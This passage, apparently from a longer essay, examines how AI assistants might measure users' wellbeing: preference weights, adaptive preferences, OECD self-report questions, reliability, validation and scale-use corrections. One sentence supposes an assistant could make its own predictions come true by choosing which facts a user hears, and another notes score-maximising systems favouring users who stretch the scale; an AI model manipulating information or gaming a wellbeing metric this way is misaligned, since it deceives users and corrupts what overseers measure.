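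The size of the gap also depends on the survey's design. In the 2012 survey, about 4,600 people compared options described as "slightly", "somewhat" or "much" higher on each aspect. Happiness and life satisfaction were among the aspects they valued most, but family, security and freedom were valued at least as much. Both surveys support the view that people want more than any one question covers, though their results differ on how much more.

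Sen's point about commitment applies here too, because many parents would accept a worse life to keep their children healthy. Benjamin and colleagues expect the difference between preference and wellbeing to be small in their surveys. That seems plausible for sleep but doubtful for children's health, which has the largest weight. Someone who thinks only self-regarding desires count towards a person's wellbeing would have to remove part of that weight, and couldn't tell from the survey how much to remove.

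### Whose weights?

Economists like preference-based measures partly because they let each person decide what is good for her. A measure that fully did this would use her own weights, include anything she cares about, and allow one aspect of her life to change the importance of another, as illness can make a career matter less. These requirements quickly become impossible to meet, because 126 aspects with only four levels each produce about 7 × 10⁷⁵ possible lives to rank.

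Researchers therefore simplify. Benjamin and colleagues considered only small changes, ignored interactions between aspects and pooled everyone's answers in their main estimates. They recommended that governments with larger budgets estimate weights for individuals, or at least for groups of similar people. But grouping looks unpromising, because they later found that preferences varied far more within demographic groups than between them, so knowing the user's age, sex and income would reveal little about her weights.

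The ICECAP-A, a questionnaire from health economics, covers just five things: stability, attachment, autonomy, achievement and enjoyment. Each has four levels, which makes 1,024 combinations, and the weights come from a survey of the population. Anyone can get a score between 0 and 1 by answering five questions. These scores can be compared between people, whereas Benjamin's index can only track one person over time. But if the user cares about achievement much more than most people do, her score will give it less weight than she would.

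An AI assistant might avoid part of this dilemma, because it could spread several hundred trade-off questions over years of conversation, but by then some of a person's early answers would be out of date. Overlap is also a problem for any long list. Adding both "not feeling anxious" and "mental health" to the index, for example, counts some of the same benefit twice.

### Wanting only what is possible

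Even perfect knowledge of what a person wants may be a misleading guide to their wellbeing. Suppose the user has lived far from her friends for so long that she has stopped wanting to see them. She would give up time with friends for little in return, so an index based on her own weights would give little weight to her isolation.

The philosopher Jon Elster compared people with adaptive preferences to Aesop's fox, who cannot reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. In his account, their preferences adjust to what is possible without their noticing. He distinguished this from deliberately learning to want less, as a Stoic might. Both kinds of people would give the same answers in a survey.

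People who have been poor or dominated all their lives often learn to want only what they can get, so a measure of satisfied wants can make severe deprivation look mild. Amartya Sen thought this a grave problem for any measure based on desire or happiness. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum wrote about Jayamma, a labourer at an Indian brick kiln who did not protest that women were paid less than men and had no chance of promotion, because she saw that as how things were. Sen and Nussbaum would look instead at what people are able to do and be, such as whether they can live in good health and choose their work.

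Adaptation isn't always a mistake. A runner who loses a leg and comes to love chess may be doing well, and it would be insulting to discount her new interest because it followed an accident. Elster suggested checking whether a preference reverses when a lost option becomes available again. If the user was offered remote work and then wanted to move home, her earlier indifference was probably adaptive. Testing this requires a change in her circumstances, or at least a believable offer of one.

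Trade-off data can easily hide resignation. Benjamin and colleagues interpret differences between people in terms of supply and demand. On their reading, someone who has little of an aspect of wellbeing and badly wants more probably faces an obstacle, while someone who has little and doesn't mind probably has different tastes. They find support for this in the average pattern across aspects. But a person who has given up on something also has little of it and doesn't mind, so a learner would mistake her resignation for taste.

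### Laundered preferences

People can also be wrong about what they would like. The user may picture her home town as it was when she left. Informed desire theories avoid this by counting what she would want if she knew the facts, a correction that philosophers call laundering. The economist John Harsanyi also wanted to exclude hostile preferences, such as those based on envy or malice.

Peter Railton refined this view by counting only what a fully informed version of a person would want for her as she actually is. A fully informed user would have no reason to spend a trial month in her home town, since she would already know how it would go. But she might well want her uninformed self to try it.

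Benjamin and colleagues call their assumption that stated preferences are unbiased "surely wrong". But they suggest that hypothetical questions already filter out some objectionable preferences, because people who answer calmly may report the preferences they endorse and leave out others, such as racist ones. These people may also give too little weight to how they will feel, so a calm answer is not necessarily a better one.

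Nobody can observe a fully informed preference, because nobody is fully informed. Researchers can tell people more and see whether their answers change, but an answer that holds after ten facts may reverse after the eleventh. Some of the relevant knowledge comes only from experience. To compare staying with leaving, the user would need to know what both lives are like from the inside. David Sobel and Connie Rosati have questioned whether one person could hold all that knowledge at once and still judge fairly, since living one life might change how she sees the other. Even complete information might leave her with no settled preference, as the case of SuperReasoner suggests.

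An assistant could more modestly predict what the user will say after she hears certain facts, then check whether it was right. That would measure a somewhat better informed preference, which may be useful. But the assistant would also choose which facts she hears and in what order, so it could make its prediction come true by leaving some out.

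## Self-reported wellbeing and how it is validated

Before she moves, the user with the well-paid job can only guess what life near her friends would be like. Six months after moving, she knows, and an assistant can ask her how it is going. She no longer has to compare lives she hasn't led or say how much salary an evening is worth. But the assistant still has to interpret her answer, and psychologists and economists have spent decades trying to work out what such answers mean.

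### The questions

The most common questions ask for a life evaluation, an overall judgement of one's life. For the Cantril ladder, people imagine steps numbered from 0 to 10, where the top is the best possible life for them and the bottom is the worst. They answer "On which step of the ladder would you say you stand now?" The life satisfaction question is more direct. In the OECD's *Core and extended survey modules* (2025), it reads "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?", with answers from 0 (not at all) to 10 (completely).

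The psychologist Ed Diener and his colleagues wrote a longer measure, the Satisfaction with Life Scale. People rate five statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). *Dimensions of Subjective Well-Being* (Kapteyn, Lee and colleagues, 2014) lists them. The first four are that the person's life is close to ideal, that its conditions are excellent, that the person is satisfied with it, and that the person has so far got the important things they want. The fifth is "If I could live my life over, I would change almost nothing." The user might still disagree with the fifth statement after a successful move, because moving home can't change her past.

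Affect questions are about feelings over a short period. In the OECD's version, people say how much of the previous day they felt happy, worried, calm or sad, from 0 (not at all) to 10 (all of the time). They rate each feeling separately because someone can be very happy and very worried on the same day. To measure meaning, the OECD asks how far people feel that "the things you do in your life are worthwhile". This question has been hard to translate. The OECD reports that in some languages people thought it was about their achievements, or about whether their actions were futile.

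Momentary methods measure feelings closer to the time they occur. *Happiness Surveys and Public Policy* (Adler, 2013) describes two. In experience sampling, a device beeps at intervals and the person rates how she feels at that moment. In day reconstruction, she recalls the day as a series of episodes and rates each one. Daniel Kahneman and his colleagues used day reconstruction with working women in Texas, who rated each episode from 0 to 6 for feelings such as enjoyment, frustration and worry. Experience sampling relies less on memory, but day reconstruction covers the whole day instead of only some moments.

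These methods supply the data for Kahneman's formula for total utility. Suppose the user rates each part of her day from −3 (very unpleasant) to +3 (very pleasant). She spends eight hours at work at −1, two hours commuting at −2 and six hours at home at +2. If the points on the scale are evenly spaced, her average is 0, and ten of her sixteen waking hours are unpleasant. Replacing the commute with two more hours at home would raise the average to 0.5. Her answer to the life satisfaction question might not change, because she may not think of her commute when she judges her life as a whole.

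### What the OECD now recommends

The OECD's 2025 guidelines recommend including three questions in general surveys, which together take about a minute to answer. The first is about life satisfaction, and the OECD would keep this one if there were room for only one. Nearly 90% of its member states already collect it. The second is about whether people feel the things they do are worthwhile. The third, which is new, is "Over the past 7 days, how would you rate your pain on average?"

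The OECD replaced three questions about the previous day's mood with one about pain. The mood questions need samples of at least 2,000 people, and ideally 5,000, while a question about the past week also works in smaller surveys. The OECD also decided that no single question could represent affect as a whole, so it chose one feeling, pain, as an example. Doctors have long used pain ratings, and researchers have linked pain to poor health, lower productivity and suicide. The question is meant to include emotional pain, but the OECD advises statistical offices to check whether people outside clinics understand it that way.

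These choices suit governments, which want short questionnaires and figures they can compare with earlier years, but an assistant that talks to the same person every week has different needs. The user dreads Mondays but may have no pain, so the third question could miss the main benefit of leaving her job. The OECD's optional questions about how satisfied people are with their job, personal relationships and free time would probably tell the assistant more. *Measuring affective components of subjective well-being* (Kudrna, Nanomi Arachchige and colleagues, 2024), a background paper for the guidelines, also suggests measuring loneliness and joy, and using shortened day reconstruction diaries. An assistant could do this more easily than a national survey could.

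The OECD's *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025) does not allow one member of a household to answer for another. By the same reasoning, an assistant that estimates a user's life satisfaction from her messages has not collected a self-report, even if it records the estimate on the same scale.

### Do people give the same answer twice?

Kapteyn and colleagues put the same questions to nearly 4,000 American adults twice, on average 27 days apart. The correlations between the two sets of answers were:

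| Measure | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Diener's five-item scale | 0.79 |
| Life satisfaction "nowadays" | 0.74 |
| Ladder, present life | 0.71 |
| Things one does are worthwhile | 0.65 |
| Happy yesterday | 0.57 |
| Anxious yesterday | 0.45 |

Life evaluations were steadier than reports of yesterday's feelings. Valid measures should show this difference, because moods change from day to day while most people's lives stay much the same. The low figure for anxiety therefore reflects real change as well as error. Diener's scale did better than any of its five statements alone, because errors in separate answers partly cancel out.

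The number of response options also matters. When Kapteyn and colleagues asked people whether they had been happy the day before, the correlation was 0.50 with seven options and 0.49 with five, but only 0.36 with yes or no. An assistant that asks about mood therefore has reason to offer more than a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down.

Correlations between people's repeated scores should fall over longer periods as their lives change. *Global positioning system technology (GPS) for psychological research*, which used Diener's scale, cites correlations of 0.82 over two months and 0.54 over four years. It also cites one of 0.50 over ten weeks, so the scale's stability has varied between samples.

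A correlation of 0.74 is good enough for comparing large groups but leaves a lot of noise in one person's answers. If nothing in people's lives changes between two surveys, then

SD of the change in a person's score = SD of scores × √(2 × (1 − reliability))

If answers have an SD of 2 points and a reliability of 0.74, measurement error alone gives the difference between two answers an SD of about 1.4 points. About one person in twenty would move by 2.8 points or more without any real change in wellbeing. If the user answers 5 before she resigns and 7 afterwards, the assistant can't tell from those two answers whether her life has improved. Averaging six monthly answers before and six after would help. If their errors were independent, a difference of about 1.2 points between the two averages would be as unusual as a difference of 2.8 points between single answers. These figures somewhat overstate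 the noise because they count real changes within a month as error.

### Friends, events and later behaviour

If life satisfaction is real and visible to others, people who know someone well should be able to estimate it. A 2009 meta-analysis by Leann Schneider and Ulrich Schimmack found an average correlation of 0.42 between people's ratings of their own wellbeing and other people's ratings of it. When Diener's team introduced its scale, it compared the scores of 53 elderly people with ratings from a long interview and found a correlation of 0.43. Alexandrova and Haybron (2016), in *Is Construct Validation Valid?*, point out that the interview ratings concerned how active these people were and how far they directed their own learning, which is not obviously the same as satisfaction.

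A correlation of 0.42 means that the two sets of ratings share about 18% of their variation. Friends evidently know something about a person's wellbeing, but partly because the person has told them, so their ratings are not fully independent evidence. When a friend's rating differs from the person's own, the correlation can't show which is right.

Scores should also respond when people's lives change. Some early research suggested that happiness hardly responded in the long run, which could mean that people adapt to almost anything or that the measures are insensitive. Lottery prizes offer a good test because chance decides who wins. Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini reported in 2020 that Swedes who had won large prizes were still more satisfied with their lives over a decade later than similar players who had not, though the effect on their happiness was smaller.

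After the Facebook experiments, a learner needs some outside reason to trust survey answers. Kaiser and Oswald (2022) provide one in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*. They used surveys that followed people in Germany, Britain and Australia for between 20 and 34 years, and checked whether satisfaction with a job, partner, home or health in one year predicted what people did by the next. People less satisfied with their jobs were more likely to change them, and people less satisfied with their partners were more likely to separate. The pattern was similar for moving house and going into hospital.

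They also compared the predictive power of a single satisfaction score with that of a whole set of economic and social variables, including income, education, employment and number of children. The table gives the share of the variation in who left that each model accounted for:

| Outcome | Country | Satisfaction score | Economic and social variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing job | Germany | 10.3% | 9.0% |
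| Changing job | Britain | 4.4% | 2.0% |
| Changing job | Australia | 20.0% | 18.6% |
| Separating | Germany | 15.4% | 15.1% |
| Separating | Britain | 19.2% | 18.0% |
| Separating | Australia | 19.3% | 19.1% |

Across the four areas of life, the single score did better in nine of twelve comparisons, but mostly by small margins. Both models also include each person's age and average tendency to leave, and the year. These shared factors may account for most of the percentages, so the table doesn't show how much satisfaction predicts by itself.

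More importantly, the design adjusts for each person's average, so it compares a person's less satisfied years with their more satisfied ones. Body weight would fail this test as a measure of height, because taller people tend to weigh more but an adult's weight can change while their height stays the same. Job satisfaction passes, which makes it more useful to an assistant that follows one user over time.

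Kaiser and Oswald tested satisfaction with particular parts of life, so their results provide little evidence about whether overall life satisfaction is equally informative. Some people may also have already decided to leave their job or partner when they answered, and given it a low rating because of that.

The evidence doesn't settle the conflict over Facebook either. Kaiser and Oswald check people's survey answers against their choices, treating leaving as an unambiguous sign of dissatisfaction. If we trust survey answers because they agree with choices, that agreement gives us no reason to prefer the answers when the two conflict, as they did over Facebook. The test does show that the answers are not just random numbers.

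### Question order, mood, candour and memory

An earlier question can change how people understand the next one. In the survey by Kapteyn and colleagues, the question about yesterday's happiness came straight after one about life satisfaction, and the answers to it resembled life evaluations more than reports of feelings. The researchers suspect that some people were still thinking about their lives in general. They didn't randomize the question order, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

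The OECD advises asking about wellbeing near the start of a survey, and never straight after questions about income, politics, discrimination or anything else likely to provoke strong feelings. An assistant can easily break this rule, for example by asking a user about her life satisfaction after she has spent half an hour complaining about her manager. It would be better to ask at a fixed time, before any conversation begins.

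Early experiments suggested that trivial events could shift people's judgements of their whole lives. In a study by Norbert Schwarz and Fritz Strack, people who had just found a dime reported greater satisfaction with life. In another, people rated their lives more highly when a disabled person was in the room. *The Arithmetic of Emotion* describes an experiment that put participants in either a pleasant or an unpleasant room. Those in the pleasant room rated their overall wellbeing higher but were less satisfied with their own housing, presumably because it compared badly with the room.

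The philosopher Daniel Hausman used findings like these to question Diener's scale, but Lange and Grünbaum note that later attempts to replicate such effects mostly found them to be small or absent. Kapteyn and colleagues cite a large study by Richard Lucas and Nicole Lawless that found no effect of the weather on life satisfaction, although earlier studies had often reported one. *The Influence of Affective State on Subjective-Report Measurements* found that putting people in a good or bad mood had little or no effect on their reports about their work, health and personality, though the experiment did not test life satisfaction.

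On retest, people's answers about life satisfaction change less than their answers about yesterday's happiness. This is also evidence that life satisfaction isn't mostly passing mood, though mood may still affect some answers on some days.

People may also give answers that make them look good. According to the OECD, they report higher wellbeing by phone than in person, and lower wellbeing online than in either, though the online difference is sometimes small. Greater candour online would explain the lower online scores, but not why people are more positive by phone than in person. Different methods may also reach different people. It is unclear whether users treat a chatbot more like an online form or like an interviewer. A user who likes her assistant might say she is doing well partly out of politeness, especially if it has just asked whether its advice helped.

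Memory is a problem for any question about the past. When Kapteyn and colleagues asked people twice which step of the ladder they had been on five years earlier, the answers correlated at 0.59, compared with 0.71 for the present. The past had not changed between the two answers, so the differences must come from memory or from how people used the ladder. The OECD has changed its question about past life satisfaction to ask about one year ago instead of five. An assistant should therefore ask the user how she is before she resigns and keep the answer, because her later memory of the job may depend on how well the move went.

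### What people have in mind

Even a careful and honest answer can mislead if the person and the researcher understand the question differently. In *What Do Happiness Data Mean?* (2021), Daniel Benjamin, Ori Heffetz, Miles Kimball and other economists asked people who had answered common wellbeing questions what period they had in mind, which areas of life they considered, and whether they counted the wellbeing of others. The responses often differed from what researchers assume when they use wellbeing data.

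Each of these differences could distort a learner's conclusions. Suppose the user answers 8 because she is thinking about the next ten years, when she expects to be near her family. A learner that takes the 8 to describe the past month will conclude that she is happy in her job. If she is thinking only about work, the learner may miss her loneliness. If she includes her brother's health, her score may rise when he recovers, even though nothing else in her life has changed. The economists found that small changes in wording help. An assistant could also ask the user what she was thinking of, which there is rarely time to do in a survey of thousands.

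Researchers also disagree about what self-reports should measure. Adler distinguishes preference utility, the extent to which a person's preferences are realised, from experience utility, the quality of their mental states. The two can differ because people care about things outside their own minds. If a user wants her brother to be well looked after, but his carers neglect him and she never finds out, her preference goes unfulfilled while her experience stays the same.

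Some economists use life satisfaction scores to put a price on things that aren't sold, which makes most sense if the scores reflect preferences. They estimate how much satisfaction rises with an extra dollar of income and with an extra unit of some good, such as clean air, then divide the second figure by the first. If an extra $10,000 a year in income went with 0.1 points more satisfaction and living near family with 0.3 points more, living near family would be worth $30,000 a year. Adler thinks satisfaction surveys are poor evidence for such prices, because people differ in what they want and how they use the scale. He argues that asking people to choose between described options is a better way to learn what they prefer.

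He finds it more natural to read wellbeing surveys as evidence of experience, but only hedonists and people with similar views think wellbeing consists entirely of experience. For everyone else, the scores measure at most one part of it. Even that part is hard to reduce to a single number. Kapteyn and colleagues used factor analysis to group questions whose answers tend to rise and fall together. Questions about pleasant and unpleasant feelings formed separate groups, so an assistant can't simply infer one kind of feeling from the other. If the user is both more joyful and more worried after she moves, someone has to decide how much joy makes up for the worry.

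Adler's distinction also helps interpret the 2018 Facebook experiment, in which leaving the site raised life satisfaction but had no clear effect on the feelings people reported by text message. Perhaps leaving improved people's opinion of their lives more than their day-to-day feelings. If so, someone who cares only about experience should give more weight to the text-message reports.

### Can validation show that a scale measures wellbeing?

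Psychologists usually check a scale through construct validation, which Alexandrova and Haybron describe in three parts. Researchers start from a plausible idea of the construct, which is what the scale is meant to measure. They check that people's answers to the different questions fit together as they should if the questions track the construct. Then they check that the scores fit what else is known, including through convergent and discriminant evidence. They judge the scale by how well it fits the evidence as a whole, not by any single result.

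Alexandrova and Haybron think this approach is sound in principle. Physicists developed thermometers in a similar way, by adjusting their instruments and their idea of temperature to each other. But Alexandrova and Haybron object that wellbeing researchers rely on statistics and neglect the question of what wellbeing is.

Very different measures can pass the same tests. In a worldwide survey, life evaluations were more closely related to material prosperity, while feelings were more closely related to whether people had been treated with respect, had friends to count on and could choose how to spend their time. Some researchers have preferred life evaluations because these respond more to income and government. But if hedonism is true, wellbeing may depend less on income than those researchers suppose, and feelings may be the better measure. Researchers can't settle this by comparing correlations,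 because they disagree about which correlations a good measure should have.

If the user takes a pay cut to live near her friends, her life evaluation might fall while her daily mood improves. Both measures have good validation evidence, but an assistant would advise her differently depending on which one it followed.

Statistics can also shape what goes into a questionnaire. PANAS, a popular affect scale, asks people how much they feel moods such as "alert", "attentive" and "proud". These words were chosen by using factor analysis to shorten a long list of English mood words. The scale omits joy, sadness, serenity and stress, though most people would think them more important to a good life than alertness.

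The findings of Kapteyn and colleagues support this criticism. The same fifteen feelings fell into two groups when people rated them on a seven-point scale, but into three when people had five options or answered yes or no. This difference comes from the response scale, since the number of options doesn't change what kinds of feelings people have. The question about worthwhile activities also grouped with life satisfaction, although the OECD cites other evidence that the two are distinct. Researchers need a view of why meaning matters before they can say whether it needs its own question.

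Alexandrova and Haybron propose a further test, normative validity, which is how well a measure reflects what is important about the thing it measures. Researchers would have to explain why, say, life satisfaction matters for wellbeing, and which theories imply that it does. If no theory of wellbeing implies that a construct matters, that should count against the measure. Alexandrova and Haybron accept that philosophers disagree and that psychologists may not want to join the debate, so they ask for at least a brief discussion of these questions whenever someone validates a scale.

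Alexandrova argued in a later book that validation, if done properly, can answer people who doubt that scales measure wellbeing at all. Lange and Grünbaum reply that this depends on why they doubt it. Validation builds confidence only if the theory behind a scale could have failed the test, so researchers must be willing to revise their theory of wellbeing when the data contradict it.

Lange and Grünbaum imagine a scale for students based on the theory that wellbeing consists in developing one's higher capacities. Suppose students with high scores turn out to be no less prone to depression than others, contrary to what the theory predicted, while a scale based on pleasure fits the other evidence better. Philosophers they call methodological naturalists would take this as some reason to abandon the first theory. Non-naturalists would not, because they think that what makes a life go well is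 a question about value, which people should settle by reflection and counterexamples, so no pattern in survey data could refute a theory of it. Lange and Grünbaum find no argument that non-naturalists should be open to revising their theories in light of validation that doesn't assume something non-naturalists deny.

A drawback of naturalism is that it lets survey data influence a judgement about value. Non-naturalists keep that judgement separate, but they can't say which scale to use until they agree on which theory is right.

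### A contented person who is deceived

Suppose the user decides to stay in her job after all because her colleagues, who mock her behind her back, have convinced her that they admire her. They keep pretending because she does much of their work. She now looks forward to work, answers 9 to the life satisfaction question, says that what she does is worthwhile, and records many pleasant afternoons in her diary.

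Every check described so far would support her answers. She gives the same answers a month later. Her friends, who have heard only her side, agree that she is happy. Her job satisfaction is high and, as Kaiser and Oswald would predict, she doesn't leave. But all this evidence depends on what she believes, so it can't show that the belief is false.

The normative validity test at least raises the right question, because whether her 9 measures wellbeing depends on what wellbeing is. A hedonist can accept the score, since her days really are pleasant. If she wants to be admired and not merely to think she is, a desire theorist can't accept it, because it shows only that she believes her desire is fulfilled. On an objective list that includes friendship, she lacks something important however satisfied she feels. Alexandrova and Haybron's test doesn't determine which theory is correct, but under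 it a company would have to state which one it relies on before calling the score a measure of wellbeing.

A naturalist could look for more data. If people in her position usually find out and suffer for it, their later scores would show that the deception had been bad for them. But if she retires without learning the truth, her scores show no later fall, and a naturalist who relies on self-reports may have to conclude that she lost nothing. A non-naturalist would say the case already shows that the scale measures something other than wellbeing, whether or not anyone like her exists.

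The naturalist's position is weakest here, because more self-reports could not reveal the harm. Without settling the philosophical dispute, an assistant can treat the 9 as good evidence of how her life seems to her and look elsewhere for evidence of whether her beliefs about it are true. It should be especially careful when those beliefs came from the assistant itself.

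## Whether wellbeing scores can be compared and averaged

A company might ask a million users how satisfied they are with their lives, then train an AI system to raise the average score. This only makes sense if the step from 4 to 5 is as big a difference in satisfaction as the step from 8 to 9, if one user's 7 means the same as another's, and if a 7 this year means what it meant last year. All three conditions depend on the reporting function, the rule by which a person turns an inner state into a number on a response scale.

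### Equal steps

Suppose both people in group A answer 5, and the two people in group B answer 2 and 7. Group A has the higher mean, 5 against 4.5. But the answers may show only the order of people's satisfaction. If a 7 corresponds to 9 on an evenly spaced scale, and 2 and 5 stay the same, B's mean is 5.5, which is higher than A's.

In 2019, the economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang showed that relabelling the answers, keeping their order but changing the distances between them, could reverse virtually every finding from such scales (summarised in Kaiser and Lepinteur, 2026, *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*). They concluded that nobody can say which of two groups is happier without strong assumptions about how people use the scale.

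A reversal requires each group to lead on some part of the scale. For two groups,

A's lead = sum over all steps of (size of step) × (share of A above it − share of B above it)

If everyone in group A answers 5, while half of group B answers 2 and the other half answers 7, A's average is 5 and B's is 4.5. A therefore leads by 0.5 when the steps between answers are equal. If the two steps from 5 to 7 cover four points instead of two, each 7 becomes a 9, B's average rises to 5.5, and B leads by 0.5. Had B's answers been split between 2 and 5 instead, no relabelling that keeps the answers in order could put B ahead, because B would not have a larger share of people than A at or above any answer.

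Ranking groups by their median answer avoids the problem, because relabelling doesn't change who is in the middle. But a median can stay the same while the unhappiest tenth of users become much unhappier, so it would be a poor target for a system meant to help them.

How much this matters depends on how unevenly people really space their answers. Kaiser and Lepinteur measure unevenness with a "cost" of non-linearity:

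cost = SD of the gaps between adjacent answers ÷ the largest SD those gaps could have

Unevenness is the SD of the gaps between adjacent scores divided by the largest SD possible. It is 0 when all the gaps are equal and 1 when a single gap takes up the whole scale. On a scale from 0 to 10, the ten gaps average one point and their SD can't exceed 3. Suppose 6 stands for 7, 7 stands for 9, 8 and 9 are evenly spaced between that 9 and the top, and scores from 0 to 5 keep their values. The gaps then have an SD of 0.58, so the unevenness is 0.19. A much milder relabelling, with an unevenness of 0.05, would bring B level with A.

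To find out what costs (measures of how unequal the steps between answers are) are realistic, Kaiser and Lepinteur asked 1,127 British and American adults how satisfied they were with their lives. The respondents then arranged sliders along a line to show how far apart they had taken the possible answers to be. Among the 883 who passed the attention and comprehension checks, the average cost was 0.17. About 36% said they had meant the steps to be equal, and very few had a cost above 0.5.

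People might make the spacing more even once they see it on a line. However, methods without sliders mostly gave similar or lower figures. In one of them, people rated how tall they were from 0 to 10 and also reported their actual height, which gave a cost of about 0.14.

Kaiser and Lepinteur call this mild non-linearity. That seems to understate it slightly, since sliders left in their random starting positions would have had a cost of about 0.3. But people stretched different steps, so some of the unevenness should cancel out in a large average.

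They then reran the regressions in 73 papers from leading economics journals and got 28,522 estimates of how wellbeing varies with factors such as income or marriage. Relabellings with a plausible cost, up to about 0.20, could reverse the sign of about 25% of these estimates. Relabellings of any cost could reverse the sign of about 60%.

The 25% is less serious than it sounds, because four-fifths of the estimates were for control variables and were never printed in the papers, and many of these were close to zero. Plausible relabellings reversed almost none of the results that the papers discussed and that were statistically significant at the 5% level. Estimates from natural experiments and randomised trials were also harder to reverse than others. Wellbeing scales did no worse than the scales economists use for trust, political preferences and attitudes to risk.

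Relabelling a response scale can remove a result's statistical significance more easily than it can reverse its sign. Of the results with *p*-values between 0.01 and 0.05, about 85% could lose significance under a plausible relabelling. The effect of six weeks off Instagram and the fall in loneliness among people who gave up AI assistants are both in this range. Kaiser and Lepinteur didn't test either result, but slightly uneven steps between scale points might be enough to make them non-significant.

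### Why trade-offs are the weak point

The size of one effect relative to another is much less stable than the sign of either effect. Nine of the papers estimated how wellbeing varied with both unemployment and the logarithm of household income. Under plausible relabellings, the average ratio of the unemployment effect to the income effect ranged from −2 to −5. If the estimates are causal, a ratio of −2 means that income would have to rise by about six times its starting level to make up for losing a job, and a ratio of −5 means a rise of about 147 times.

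More data narrows the range of estimates but doesn't eliminate it. Using a sample of 1.2 million Americans, Kaiser and Lepinteur estimated that someone on the median income would need about $226,000 a year to make up for the effect of unemployment on their wellbeing, assuming equal steps between points on the wellbeing scale. When they allowed the steps to be unequal, up to 0.20 on their measure of departure from equal steps, the estimate ranged from $186,000 to $312,000.

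A reliable positive or negative sign is enough for a learner that only needs to know whether friendship is good for people. But most advice involves giving up one good thing for another. Suppose that if the user with the well-paid job moved home, living near her family would raise her life satisfaction by 0.5 points and the pay cut would lower it by 0.4. Both effects might keep their signs under every plausible relabelling, but the advice depends on which effect is larger. If the ratio of the benefit to the loss were more than a fifth smaller, she should stay where she is.

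A system trained to maximise an average wellbeing score treats equal gains in score as equally good. If one version of an assistant raises some users from 2 to 4 and another raises the same number of users from 7 to 9, the average rises by the same amount. Which version does more good depends on how much wellbeing each step on the scale represents, which nobody has measured precisely.

### Equal meaning across people

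Even if the steps on each person's scale were equal in size, two people could use different parts of the scale. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, measured this with calibration questions, which should have the same true answer for everyone. Their 3,358 American respondents used a slider from 0 to 100 to rate how dark a circle was, how curvy a line was, and how good a person's memory was, based on a short description. If one person rates the same circles higher than another does, the difference presumably comes from how they use the scale.

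The answers suggested that people differ in two main ways. Some give higher numbers across the board, which is a shift. Some spread their answers more widely, which is a stretch. Ignoring random error,

answer = 60 + shift + stretch × (common-scale score − 60)

where the common-scale score is what respondents on average would answer if they were in that person's state. The 60 is the point on the scale around which people's answers spread out in this sample. To correct an answer, one runs the formula backwards:

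common-scale score = 60 + (answer − 60 − shift) ÷ stretch

In an invented example with two users, Ana has a shift of 8 and a stretch of 1.2, and Ben has a shift of −4 and a stretch of 0.9.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Rates a circle that people on average rate 40 | 44 | 38 |
| Rates a circle that people on average rate 80 | 92 | 74 |
| Answers the life satisfaction question | 80 | 74 |
| Corrected life satisfaction | 70 | 80 |

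Ana's answer is six points higher than Ben's, but after the correction she is ten points less satisfied than he is. These values are well within the range that Benjamin and colleagues found, where shifts had a standard deviation of about 8 points and 95% of people had a stretch between 0.4 and 1.6.

Differences in stretch distort the total when a learner adds up changes in scores. If two users improve by the same ten points on the common scale, the one with a stretch of 1.6 will report a gain of 16 and the one with a stretch of 0.4 will report a gain of 4. The learner would count the first user's improvement four times as heavily, so it would get the highest total by concentrating on people who use the whole scale.

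Benjamin and colleagues advise against correcting each user's answers as in the table. Even with 18 calibration questions, the typical standard error of a person's estimated stretch was 0.27. If Ben's true stretch were lower or higher than his estimate by that amount, his corrected score would be 89 or 75, respectively. Anyone with an estimated stretch near zero would get an absurd score. The researchers therefore correct averages and correlations for whole groups, which is enough to compare two versions of a product but not to tell whether Ana needs more help than Ben.

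An assistant could ask more calibration questions over time, but people's use of the scale also changes. Over about seven weeks, only 55% of the variation in shifts persisted, compared with nearly 90% for stretches. This weakens the usual argument for following one person over time, that her habits with the scale cancel out. A company could also predict little about scale use from what it knows about its users, since age, income, religion and other background facts explained only 7% of the variation in shifts and 14% in stretches.

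The correction hardly changed the links between life satisfaction and people's circumstances. It changed the links with anxiety more, because the average anxiety answer was near 55, where groups used the scale differently, while the average life satisfaction answer was near 70, where they used it similarly.

Correcting for scale use and response error changed the spread of scores most. It cut the variance of the four main wellbeing measures by more than half, though about four-fifths of that reduction came from response error. The effects researchers report in standard deviations (SDs) may therefore be too small by a factor of about 1.5. If so, the 0.06 SD gain from leaving Facebook would be about 0.09 SD, which is still small.

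There is some evidence that the corrections work. People's ratings of their own height from 0 to 100 matched their height in feet and inches much better afterwards, with the standardised slope rising from 0.49 to 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect match. Height is a much simpler thing to rate than a life, however, and Benjamin and colleagues have several reservations about their own method:

- People may fill in the gaps in a written description with details from their own lives, so they aren't all rating the same thing. Average ratings of the descriptions correlated at 0.39 with average wellbeing answers, compared with 0.12 for the circles and other images. The descriptions may be more relevant to wellbeing, or this bias may have inflated their correlation.
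- Habits common to all kinds of questions account for only about three-fifths of the differences in scale use. Images avoid the bias in descriptions but can't pick up habits specific to questions about one's life.
- The method assumes that everyone would rank the same lives in the same order. That is plausible for memory but doubtful for life satisfaction, since Ana may care mostly about her career and Ben about his children.

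The common scale shows what the average respondent would answer, and a one-point rise on it may still mean a larger change in wellbeing at some points than at others. Treating the corrected average as a measure of a group's welfare also requires assuming that people understood the question as the researcher did, and that adding up their scores is a fair way to combine their wellbeing. The second assumption is a moral judgement, which calibration questions can't settle.

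### Equal meaning over time

In 1974 the economist Richard Easterlin pointed out that richer people are happier than poorer people at any one time, but average happiness in the United States had not risen with national income. Researchers have since reported this pattern, called the Easterlin paradox, in many countries, though some economists dispute it.

One explanation is adaptation, which economists call the hedonic treadmill. People's aspirations rise with their incomes, so they feel no more satisfied than before. Another is rescaling, in which people do feel more satisfied but also raise their idea of the best possible life, and so mark their own lives more strictly. Prati and Senik (2026), in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, write the difference roughly as

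adaptation: score = *f*(*h*(*c*, *a*))

rescaling: score = *f*(*h*(*c*), *a*)

where *c* is a person's circumstances, *a* her aspirations, *h* how satisfied she feels and *f* her reporting function. Aspirations change the feeling in the first case and only the number in the second.

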